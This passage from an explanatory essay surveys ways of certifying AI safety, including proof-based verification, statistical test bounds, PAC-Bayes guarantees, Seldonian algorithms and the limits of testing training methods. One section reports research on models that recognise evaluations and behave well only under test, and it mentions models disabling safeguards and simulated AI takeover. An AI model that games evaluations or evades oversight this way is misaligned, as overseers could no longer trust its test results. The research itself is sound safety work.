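| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

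The middle method uses how attention blends information. If a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The method that needs the least computation replaces parts of the model with simpler approximations and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible.

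That assumption is the main obstacle to using the approach on larger models. When the researchers approximated three connected matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. In a network with dozens of layers, they could build up at many more points.

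Follow-up work uses the method as much to judge explanations as to assure models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits the method to Gross and colleagues and to later papers by Wu and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends the method because a more accurate explanation should yield a tighter bound from a shorter proof. This helps researchers, but it doesn't bring a safety guarantee for a large model much closer.

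### Estimates for random networks and trained ones

If worst-case assumptions make proofs worthless, one response is to aim for a good estimate instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the compact-proofs work, is trying to calculate a network's behavior from its weights, without running it on samples. This matters most for rare events. If a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses, a million tests will probably miss it, but studying the weights might still reveal how it could happen. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

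So far the method works on networks that haven't been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights over random inputs. It does this by tracking an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could usefully measure.

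This result concerns a class of networks. ARC measured the average error over random weights, and the method relies on statistical regularities in such networks that training disrupts. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that an estimator needs no "explanation" of a random network, because the network has no learned structure to point out.

A trained network does have such structure, and even a tiny one is hard to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For one with 432 parameters, ARC would regard just matching sampling's performance as "a major research breakthrough". ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about the structure that matters and updating that advice at every training step, but it expects this to be much harder than the random case.

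Even a good estimate lacks the guarantee of a proof. It could be badly wrong, with no sign of the error, if the model contained a mechanism that the estimator did not account for.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about networks are of limited use unless they connect to harm in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to make this connection with three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings behave, including how they respond to what it does.
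- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. The guarantee may be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition is a small example of the idea. The system is a neural network that controls a drone moving in two dimensions. The world model is another small network, trained to imitate the drone's physics. The specification concerns stability, meaning that the drone should settle down after a disturbance. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools resolved all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs are about the imitated drone, so they apply to the real one only if the imitation is good enough.

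People can write the world model and specification once for a given use, but they have to run the verifier on each thing that needs approval. If that thing is a controller, the check applies only to that trained model, and anyone who retrains the controller has to repeat the check. If an AI system produces code, designs or plans, the verifier can check each output instead of the system.

Critics can object that harm in the open world is hard to specify. A chatbot might be required never to contribute to serious injury, but whether its advice does so depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. A world model would have to predict all of this, and nobody can write a formula for the result. A capable system might also meet the specification with a plan that its writers would never have accepted.

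*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. A world model needn't be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. Where its builders are uncertain, they can allow for more possible effects than will really occur. This is a good reply for a drone, a power grid or a piece of software, where engineers can list what matters. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because the proposal also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and almost everything is relevant to a specification like "no serious harm to anyone".

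Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to carry out these ideas, has moved towards the easier cases. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, originally led the programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's direction and leadership later changed.

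In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce formally verified work. It is starting with cybersecurity, where an earlier American military research programme showed that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

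The programme, which ends in late 2027, still plans to verify some systems that contain neural networks. One design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers their combined behaviour. But most of the proposed applications concern things AI produces, such as programs and chip designs. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

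## What do tests of one model certify?

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model behaves, so developers mostly rely on tests. A test shows only what a model did on the inputs someone tried, but with enough tests, developers can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often the model will fail on other inputs.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from those a model will meet in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were ε or higher, it would pass each test with a probability of at most 1 − ε. The chance of it passing all n would then be at most

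(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−nε)

This is no more than δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε clean tests. The exact numbers are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

Raising confidence takes few extra tests, but ruling out rarer failures takes many more. If people ask a model a billion questions a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day, and ruling out a higher rate takes 3 million tests without a failure. These numbers don't depend on the model's size.

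The bound holds only if the tester fixes the model before drawing the tests and the tests are new to it. If a developer trains on the test inputs, or adjusts the model after seeing the results, the guarantee no longer applies. The inputs must also be independent draws from the same distribution as real use, so 299 rewordings of one question are worth little more than a single test. The tester must also notice failures. If the scoring catches only half of them, the tester needs about twice as many tests for the same bound.

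The 95% describes the test, not the model. At most 5% of models that fail at least 1% of the time would pass the test. If a training method produced only such models, a few might still pass, and all of those would still fail at least 1% of the time.

People sometimes use "passed" in a much weaker sense, to mean that testers looked for harm and found nothing statistically significant. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that made a model slightly worse than the permitted limit in one of 32 areas. A rule that released the update unless tests detected harm approved it 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required positive evidence of acceptable performance in every area. Under the first rule, a developer can improve the odds of approval by testing less.

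### Bounds that hold for every model at once

Training selects a model for doing well on the training examples, and that model may have merely memorised them. Developers have far more training data than fresh test data, but to count the training data as evidence too, they need a bound that holds for every model that training might have picked.

Let H be the set of all those models and |H| their number. Any one bad model has a chance of at most e^(−nε) of getting n random examples right. Adding up these chances, the probability that at least one bad model in H does so is at most |H| e^(−nε). This is no more than δ when

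n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a modern network with one billion 16-bit parameters, the extra term, ln|H|, is about 11 billion, because the parameters have 2^(16 billion) possible settings. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a developer would need about 10^12 training examples, all of which the model got right, compared with 299 examples for a test of one fixed model.

A bound of this kind shows that the examples are unlikely to be misleading about any model in H, so a developer can choose whichever model scores best and still trust its score. The conclusion is still a limit on that one model's failure rate. It doesn't show that every model in H is safe, since H includes models that fail on everything.

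### Can compression make these bounds useful?

The calculation above treats all the models in H alike. *PAC-Bayes* bounds allow an analyst to favour some models over others, as long as the analyst fixes the preference before seeing the data. One common way is to favour models with short descriptions. The analyst chooses a code that can represent any model as a string of bits, and gives a model with an L-bit description a share 2^(−L) of the permitted error δ. For a suitable code the shares add up to no more than one, and the requirement becomes

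n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The model's compressed size now matters, rather than its number of parameters. Fine-tuning helps a great deal because, if the base model existed before anyone collected the examples, the compressed code only has to describe the changes fine-tuning made.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to "judges", language models that flag unsafe answers from other models. In one version, they restrict the changes to an eight-billion-parameter judge so tightly that 80 bits describe them. By the formula above, ruling out a failure rate of 1% then requires about 6,000 error-free examples.

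Real judges make errors, so the guarantees are looser. Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four datasets. On the largest, with about 300,000 labelled examples, they could guarantee error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. On another dataset, they obtained informative bounds from only 792 examples. LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model with less computation, gave no useful bound in any of their experiments, because its changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Compressing the judges made the guarantees possible, but on the largest dataset their error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

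Progress on other measures has also been quick. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the first non-trivial bounds for language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained bounds that improve as models grow. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, have since produced the tightest bounds for models with billions of parameters. They train a "student" model on text it generates itself, while a "teacher" model selects which samples to use, and they count only the information in the teacher's selections. But the bound applies to how well the student predicts the next piece of text, and a model that does this very well can still give dangerous advice.

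In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study behaviour closer to what users care about. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, rewarding it for correct answers. The accuracy they could guarantee was within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured.

For a developer with plenty of labelled data, a held-out test is still the better tool. Setting aside 30,000 of the 300,000 examples would give a 95% upper limit only 0.7 percentage points above the measured error rate, without any compression. Compression bounds are more attractive when labels are scarce or researchers want to understand why a model generalises. They still require test inputs that match use. Lamb and colleagues' guarantees no longer hold if anyone changes the model being judged,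 its instructions or the mix of prompts it receives.

### Aligned-PAC: testing on a sample of requirements

Every bound so far assumes one way of scoring the model and one distribution of inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Alignment via Generalization* that this leaves out the central problem of alignment, because a model can score well on its stated objective without doing what people want. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many humans roll slowly through stop signs, so better imitation can mean worse driving. Hazards are also so rare that they barely affect the average score, so a model that predicts ordinary driving slightly better could outscore a rival even if it hits obstacles more often.

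Their framework, *Aligned-PAC*, replaces the single objective with many separate requirements. Each requirement t has three parts: a loss ℓ_t that scores the model's behaviour from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), a distribution D_t of situations, and a threshold τ_t for the acceptable average loss. For a model h, the average loss is

r_t(h) = E[ℓ_t(h, x)], with x drawn from D_t

and h meets the requirement if r_t(h) ≤ τ_t. One requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations, and another might limit jerky steering on ordinary roads. Smoother steering can't make up for extra collisions.

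The requirements themselves come from a distribution 𝒯. Developers train on some of them, and the aim is a model that also meets the ones they left out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure the difference with a *misalignment gap*. They first define the average squared violation over any distribution of requirements Q:

R(h; Q) = E[max(0, r_t(h) − τ_t)²], with t drawn from Q

The gap is then

G(h) = R(h; 𝒯) − R(h; 𝒯_train)

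where 𝒯_train gives equal weight to each training requirement. A large positive gap means that the model's success in training overstates how well it meets requirements in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements. A model that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

Estimating the gap to within 0.05 at 95% confidence by the paper's simplest method requires 14,023 fresh requirements with 20 examples of each, plus the same total number of examples from the training requirements. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples in total, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of fresh requirements must grow in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error.

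Their Theorem 4 gives a cheaper certificate, which doesn't estimate the gap but limits the share of requirements that the model seriously violates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish training and fix the model.
2. Draw n_v fresh requirements from 𝒯.
3. For each one, draw k_v fresh examples and calculate the model's average loss.
4. Accept the model only if every average is within its threshold.

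The numbers needed, rounded up, are

n_v = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

k_v = ln 2 / (2γ²)

A model that violates more than a fraction ε of requirements by more than a margin γ has at most a δ chance of being accepted. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, certification requires 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total.

The proof is the zero-failure argument with an allowance for noise. Suppose the model violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. If the tester draws one of those requirements, 35 examples will miss the violation at most half the time. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray by chance. Each draw therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing a violation, and the chance that all 120 draws miss is at most 0.975^120, or just under 5%. If testers could check each requirement perfectly, about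 60 draws would be enough.

### Why doesn't the training method matter?

The certificate holds for whatever model training returned. The only chance events in the proof are the draws of requirements and examples, which happen after the model is fixed. Because the proof considers only one model, it needs no ln|H| term. The certificate holds even if the developer used a bad method or tried to cheat, as long as nobody could foresee the tests or tailor the model to them.

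For the same reason, the certificate doesn't apply to the next model from the same method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a developer must train on before a model will meet unseen ones. They offer a training procedure, *proxy-boosting*, which repeatedly trains new models with more weight on the requirements that earlier models violated, then picks one of these models at random for each use. With high probability, the combination meets all the training requirements, provided that a single model could meet every requirement by a margin and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model. Fresh tests of each resulting combination are needed to determine whether it also meets unseen requirements.

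The choice of requirements is just as open. A thousand nearly identical requirements may cover little of what people want, and a requirement nobody thought of can't be drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest asking an AI agent to generate requirements, but warn that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test. Many companies also work from a fixed list instead of a distribution. They could hold back a random part of the list, but the certificate would then cover only that list.

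The numbers in the example are also too lax for catastrophic risks. The certificate allows a model to violate 5% of requirements by any amount, and "never help to make a nerve agent" could be among them. It also doesn't count violations smaller than the margin, so a model permitted to fail 2% of the time might fail 12% of the time. Developers can test the most serious requirements separately, with a smaller margin. At a margin of 0.001, the general formula requires 346,574 examples per requirement. If the requirement permits no failures, the zero-failure argument reduces this to 693.

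A good model can fail the test too. Suppose every requirement permits a 10% failure rate and the model's true failure rate is 2% on each. It passes any one requirement about 99.5% of the time, because it would need at least four failures in 35 examples to exceed the limit. But it has to pass all 120 requirements, and it will fail at least one about 46% of the time, which will tempt the developer to try again.

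### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the safety test part of the training procedure. They call the resulting procedures *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, defined so that zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerable probability δ. The algorithm a, applied to random data D, must satisfy

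Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A simple Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose a candidate model.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper limit on g for that model, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the limit is zero or less, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

An unacceptable candidate has at most a δ chance of passing the test in step 4, so the whole algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning an unacceptable model. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that this holds however step 2 chooses the candidate, as long as it doesn't use D₂. The algorithm is a statistical version of the compiler that releases only code its validator accepts. Testing one model at a time gives a class-level guarantee, because it limits the probability that the combined procedure returns a dangerous model.

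One experiment used records from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian one never did so in 200 trials. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to language models.

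"No Solution Found" counts as a success under this guarantee, so the models an algorithm does return may be less reliable than 1 − δ suggests. If every candidate is unacceptable, the algorithm will usually return nothing, but anything it does return will be unacceptable. The guarantee also covers only one run.

### What if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes?

Suppose a developer trains 20 bad models, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of them passes is

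1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Using fresh tests for every model doesn't lower the 64% figure, which already assumes independent tests. Thomas and colleagues note that the chance that k runs of a Seldonian algorithm will return at least one unacceptable model can be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly over the limit. With no correction, the search released one of them in 97.5% of trials.

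The 5% chance of passing applies to models right at the limit, and worse models are less likely to pass. In a test of 299 inputs with a limit of 1%, a model that fails 2% of the time has a 0.24% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is about 5%. With an honest test and a moderate number of attempts, retraining mainly lets through models that are a little worse than the limit.

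The standard correction is to divide δ by the number of attempts J. With 20 attempts, each model must pass at a level of 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of releasing a bad one below 5%. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 100 candidates, this correction cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%. The cost is modest, since the zero-failure bound becomes

n ≥ (ln J + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 20 attempts and a limit of 1%, the developer needs 597 clean tests per model instead of 299. The formula is the same as the bound for every model in H, with the 20 tested models counted instead of the 2^(16 billion) that training might have produced.

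A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can halve the level each time, using 2.5% for the first model, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth model would need 988 clean tests. Another option is to test the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The developer may release any model that passed before then. A bad model can get through only if the first bad one in the order passes, so the chance of this is at most 5%. But the developer can't continue after a failure, as they would when retraining until a model passes.

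A developer can use one set of tests for all the candidate models it fixes in advance. But if the results from one model influence the next, the developer needs new tests or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a valid plan for repeated testing drawn up beforehand. An outsider can't apply any of these corrections to a single reported pass without knowing how many models the developer tried, including the ones it discarded.

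### What if the model recognises the test?

The corrections for repeated attempts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model that can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, could pass any number of tests.

We can work out how much this weakens the bound. Let d be the largest possible difference between the share of test inputs and the share of real inputs that fall in any one group. If the failure rate on test inputs is at most ε, the failure rate in use is at most

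ε + d

With an even mix of test and real inputs, the best possible detector would identify them correctly a share (1 + d)/2 of the time. If that share is 60%, then d is 0.2, and 299 clean tests support a limit no lower than 21% on the failure rate for real inputs. More tests reduce ε but not d. This limit assumes the worst case, in which the model uses every difference it could detect between test and real inputs.

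Models do detect such differences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of test awareness in their own models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This was reasonable because one of the conditions for drawing a conclusion no longer held.

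Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Recognising a test can also make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences.

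Keeping only the models that pass a test can increase the share that are bad in ways the test misses. Suppose half of all training runs yield an openly bad model, and 1% yield a bad model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. If a test catches all of the openly bad models and none of the disguised ones, the disguised models will make up 2% of those that pass, up from 1% of all models.

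Developers can reduce d by building tests from real user requests, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. They can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The adjustment worked, but the researchers had put the hidden behaviour there themselves. Tests built from real requests, meanwhile, cover only situations that have already arisen. The records may contain no case in which a model had a real chance to disable its safeguards, so tests drawn from them could miss a model that would misbehave only then.

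## Can testing show that a training method is safe?

Testing one model reveals little about the next model from the same method. A developer who wants a claim to cover every model the method can produce could test the method itself, by running it many times and checking each model. Luo and Barber found that such testing can establish very little about method risk, the average risk of the models a method produces, unless the testers have many times more data than one training run uses.

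### How much data does it take?

Luo and Barber study *black-box tests*, in which testers can run the method but can't read its code. The testers start with N examples and can train any finite number of models on parts of the data, altered copies of it or simulated data. They can choose each run based on earlier results and study every resulting model as closely as they wish. They then either certify that the method risk is below a limit τ or decline to.

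The test has to be reliable for every method and every kind of data. If the method risk is really τ or higher, the testers may certify it with a probability of at most α. The test's *power* is the chance that it certifies a method that deserves it. When the loss has a maximum and there are infinitely many possible examples, Luo and Barber's Theorem 2 says that the power is at most

α × (1 + (τ − R(A)) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

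Here n is the number of examples in one training set, so N/n is the number of separate training sets that the data would fill. R(A) is the true method risk, and R_max is the highest risk any model could have. (The exact theorem uses a value slightly above τ, which makes no practical difference when N is large.)

Suppose the limit is 10%, α is 5%, the worst possible model always fails, and the method is in fact perfect. The expression in brackets is then 1/0.9, and the limits on power are:

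| Training sets' worth of data | Highest possible chance of certifying a perfect method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 29 | 100% |

Testers who ignored the method and certified it at random 5% of the time would also meet the reliability condition. With only as much data as one training set contains, even the best possible test does little better.

### Why can't cleverer testing help?

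Barber sketches the proof in *Evaluating algorithms and model classes* by constructing a bad method that looks like a good one. The new method, A*, works like the perfect method A unless the training data contains one very rare example, in which case it returns a model that always fails. If that example is just common enough to appear in 10% of training sets, A* has a method risk of 10%, so a reliable test may certify it at most 5% of the time.

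Testers with one training set's worth of data have a 90% chance of missing the rare example. If they miss it, they have no realistic chance of inventing it themselves, so A* behaves exactly like A in every run they try. If they certify A with probability p, they must certify A* with probability at least 0.9p. Since this can't exceed 5%, p is at most 5.6%. With ten training sets' worth, the chance of missing the rare example falls to 35%, and the limit on p rises to 14%. With 29, the chance falls below 5%, and the argument no longer restricts p.

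The number 29 comes from the zero-failure bound used to test a single model, applied to training sets instead of inputs. For a limit of 1%, testers would need enough data for 299 training sets.

A very simple test comes close to the theoretical maximum when each result is a pass or a fail:

1. Divide the data into separate batches of n + 1 examples.
2. In each batch, train a new model on n examples with a fresh random seed.
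3. Test that model on the one remaining example.
4. Certify the method if there are few enough failures.

Each batch is an independent test, and its chance of failure equals the method risk. With 29 batches, the testers can certify any method that passes them all, because a method with a 10% risk would do so with a probability of only 4.7%. With ten batches, such a method would have a 35% chance of a clean record. To stay reliable, the testers would have to certify only one clean record in seven, chosen at random, so even a method that never fails would have only a 14% chance of being certified.

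In the worst case, testing each model on more than one input doesn't help. Every model from A* either always fails or never does, so a second input gives the same result as the first. More inputs per model would help a great deal if a method's models all had similar risks, but black-box testers can't assume that they do.

The figure of 29 also applies only to a perfect method. If a method's true risk is 5%, half the limit, the same amount of data gives it at most a 24% chance of being certified.

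Testing can show even less if harm has no maximum. Luo and Barber's Theorem 1 shows that the power then never exceeds α, however much data the testers have, because a model harmful enough to push the average over the limit could be too rare for any test to find. Testers can avoid this by certifying how often a method's models do serious harm instead of the average amount of harm, but the certificate then doesn't cover how bad the remaining failures could be.

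Comparing two methods is about as hard. If a new alignment method's risk were ten percentage points lower than the old one's, testers would need at least 32 training sets' worth of data before a reliable black-box test could be certain to detect the improvement.

### What can an AI developer do about it?

A company that trains a language model on most of the useful text it can find doesn't have two datasets like that, let alone 29. It could instead make a narrower claim, about the models it would get by training on the same text with different random seeds. That would require no new data, but the company would still have to pay for 29 full training runs to support a limit of 10%.

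Repeating the training is more practical for fine-tuning. If a method fine-tunes a fixed base model on 2,400 examples, 29 separate training sets require about 70,000 examples. The resulting claim would cover that procedure applied to that base model. A dangerous flaw in the base model that fine-tuning never removes would appear in all 29 runs, so it would be at least as easy to find as in a single model.

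Testers can also use knowledge of how the method works, since Theorem 2 applies only when they treat it as a black box. A Seldonian algorithm, for instance, has a class-level guarantee without repeated runs, because a proof covers its built-in safety test. Under Theorem 2, an outsider who can't see that test can't establish the same guarantee by running the algorithm.

### When is one model enough?

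If every training run produces nearly the same model, testing one of them is enough. Statisticians study this through *algorithmic stability*. One measure, β, is the average change in a model's loss on a new input when someone removes a single example from its training data. For methods that involve no randomness, Luo and Barber show that

average of |R(f) − R(A)| ≤ 2nβ

With 10,000 training examples and a β of one in a million, a model's risk differs from the method risk by at most two percentage points on average. Tests of one model would then be good evidence about the method.

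Stability has to be about that extreme to be useful. If testers know only that β is at most 2/n, for losses between 0 and 1, the limits on power are the same as if they knew nothing about stability. With 10,000 examples, 2/n is 0.0002, and A* shows why a bound that small isn't enough. Any one training example has about a one in 100,000 chance of being the rare one, so removing it almost never matters, and β is only about 0.00001. Across 10,000 examples, though, those chances add up, and one run in ten includes the rare one and produces a model that always fails.

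The formula also leaves out random seeds. A method could respond smoothly to changes in its data and still go wrong with some seeds, so a language-model developer would need separate evidence about seeds.

Testers can't easily establish stability by experiment either. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) derive similar limits from the amount of training testers can do. Suppose testers want to certify that leaving out one example noticeably changes a prediction in fewer than one case in 10,000. To be sure of certifying even a perfectly stable method at an error level of 5%, they would need about 30,000 training runs. Proofs of stability exist for some simple methods, such as predicting from the most similar past cases, but many modern methods are visibly unstable or too complicated to analyse.

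### What does cross-validation measure?

Data scientists who can't spare a separate test set often use *cross-validation*. In the usual version, they divide their data into ten parts, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested on each part once, then average the error rates. Many then train a final model on all the data and report the average as that model's error rate.

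The cross-validation average estimates method risk rather than the final model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove this for ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, under standard assumptions about the noise. For a given set of training inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, so it can't show whether chance has produced an unusually bad model. The two are independent because the true error depends on the fitted line, while the estimate depends only on how far the data points lie from that line, and in this setting those distances are unrelated to the line itself.

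So people often quote an estimate for the whole class of models as if it were for their particular model. The estimate can also seem more precise than it is. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Cross-validation uses each data point for both training and testing, so its ten results are correlated, and the usual formula for the intervals ignores this. A modified version, *nested cross-validation*, came close to the intended 10% in many of their examples.

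Theorem 2 applies to every form of cross-validation, because cross-validation is itself a black-box test. Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, but any two of them share eight-ninths of their training data. The full dataset is only about 1.1 times the size of one training set, which limits the test's power to about 6% in the earlier example. Cross-validation often gives a good estimate in practice, but without further assumptions nobody can turn that estimate into a guarantee.

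### Testing a method in simulated worlds

If real data is scarce, developers could simulate it. Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the whole process that produces an aligned model:

1. Write the process as a program that takes training data and produces a trained, aligned model.
2. Build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and a program that decides what counts as failure.
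3. Run the entire process in each environment, and let the resulting model act there.
4. Record whether it fails.

Failure can be anything the designers can write a program to recognise, such as unfair treatment, an AI takeover or the death of everyone. This would make a principle like "don't kill everyone" precise, at least within the simulation. Researchers could also let a disaster run its course, which they can't do in reality. Kalai suggests that testing a training method this way could be easier than evaluating a superintelligent model directly, because the method is code that people wrote.

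The guarantee has the same form as one from testing a single model. Suppose researchers draw 299 environments independently from some distribution, and the process succeeds in all of them. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail in less than 1% of environments from that distribution. Each draw includes new training data and a new model, so this is a class-level claim. Aligned-PAC applies similar reasoning to a sample of requirements, but it keeps the model fixed.

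Kalai's guarantee is about simulated worlds, and it extends to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution. Kalai acknowledges that this is the proposal's awkward point. The real world was not drawn from a distribution that researchers designed, and no number of successful simulations can show that it resembles the simulated worlds, so the proposal has to assume that it does. Luo and Barber's tests may also use simulated data, but Theorem 2 still limits what they can establish about the real distribution.

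Kalai answers that variety helps. If researchers build one detailed simulation and get something wrong, they have no guarantee. A process that works in hundreds of very different worlds is more likely to work in one that nobody anticipated, much as a drug that is safe in many people, or even many animals, is more likely to be safe for you. This is a good reason to prefer many simulations to one, but it doesn't justify a particular number like 1%, which depends on how the designers chose the worlds.

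The simulations could also share a flaw. If the same language model writes the training data for every environment, its blind spots will affect all of them. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which describes another simulation-based framework, recommends checking whether a simulator reproduces known failures. Where the evidence that it does is weak, the paper treats the results as bounds under stated assumptions, not as real-world frequencies.

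Testing would be very expensive because each environment needs its own run of the whole process. Kalai describes efficiency as an open problem and warns that the simulators could be too strict or too simple. A process might look safe only because the simulated world was too simple for it to produce a model capable of serious harm.

Kalai said that the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper, without naming it, and that there was no paper on the proposal itself. The most likely source is *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which studies learning from several "domains". In its example, a program learns to classify road signs from photographs taken in Florida, Wyoming and Alabama, and must then classify signs from states that were not in its training data. The states are drawn from a distribution over domains, just as Kalai's environments are drawn from a distribution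 over worlds.

Garg and colleagues prove that efficient learning of this kind is possible in three settings. They also tested whether one of their algorithms could distinguish university web pages about courses from those about staff or students. Some features were good predictors at one university but not at another, and discarding them improved predictions for universities outside the training data. But they point out that no program can be expected to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one. Kalai's proposal has the same limitation, since the real world could be just as unfamiliar.

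### How much do models from one method differ?

Theorem 2 accounts for the worst possible training method. Real methods may be much better, so it matters how much their models vary in practice.

In the influential early study *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models that differed in little more than their random seeds. The models in a group scored almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera. The researchers attributed this to *underspecification*, meaning that many different models fit the training data equally well and the training method doesn't determine which of them it will find.

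Alignment can depend on the seed too, as it did for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. Their two seeds per model were enough to show that the outcome can vary, but far too few to estimate how often training produces a misaligned model. If a method produced one 20% of the time, two runs would both produce aligned models 64% of the time.

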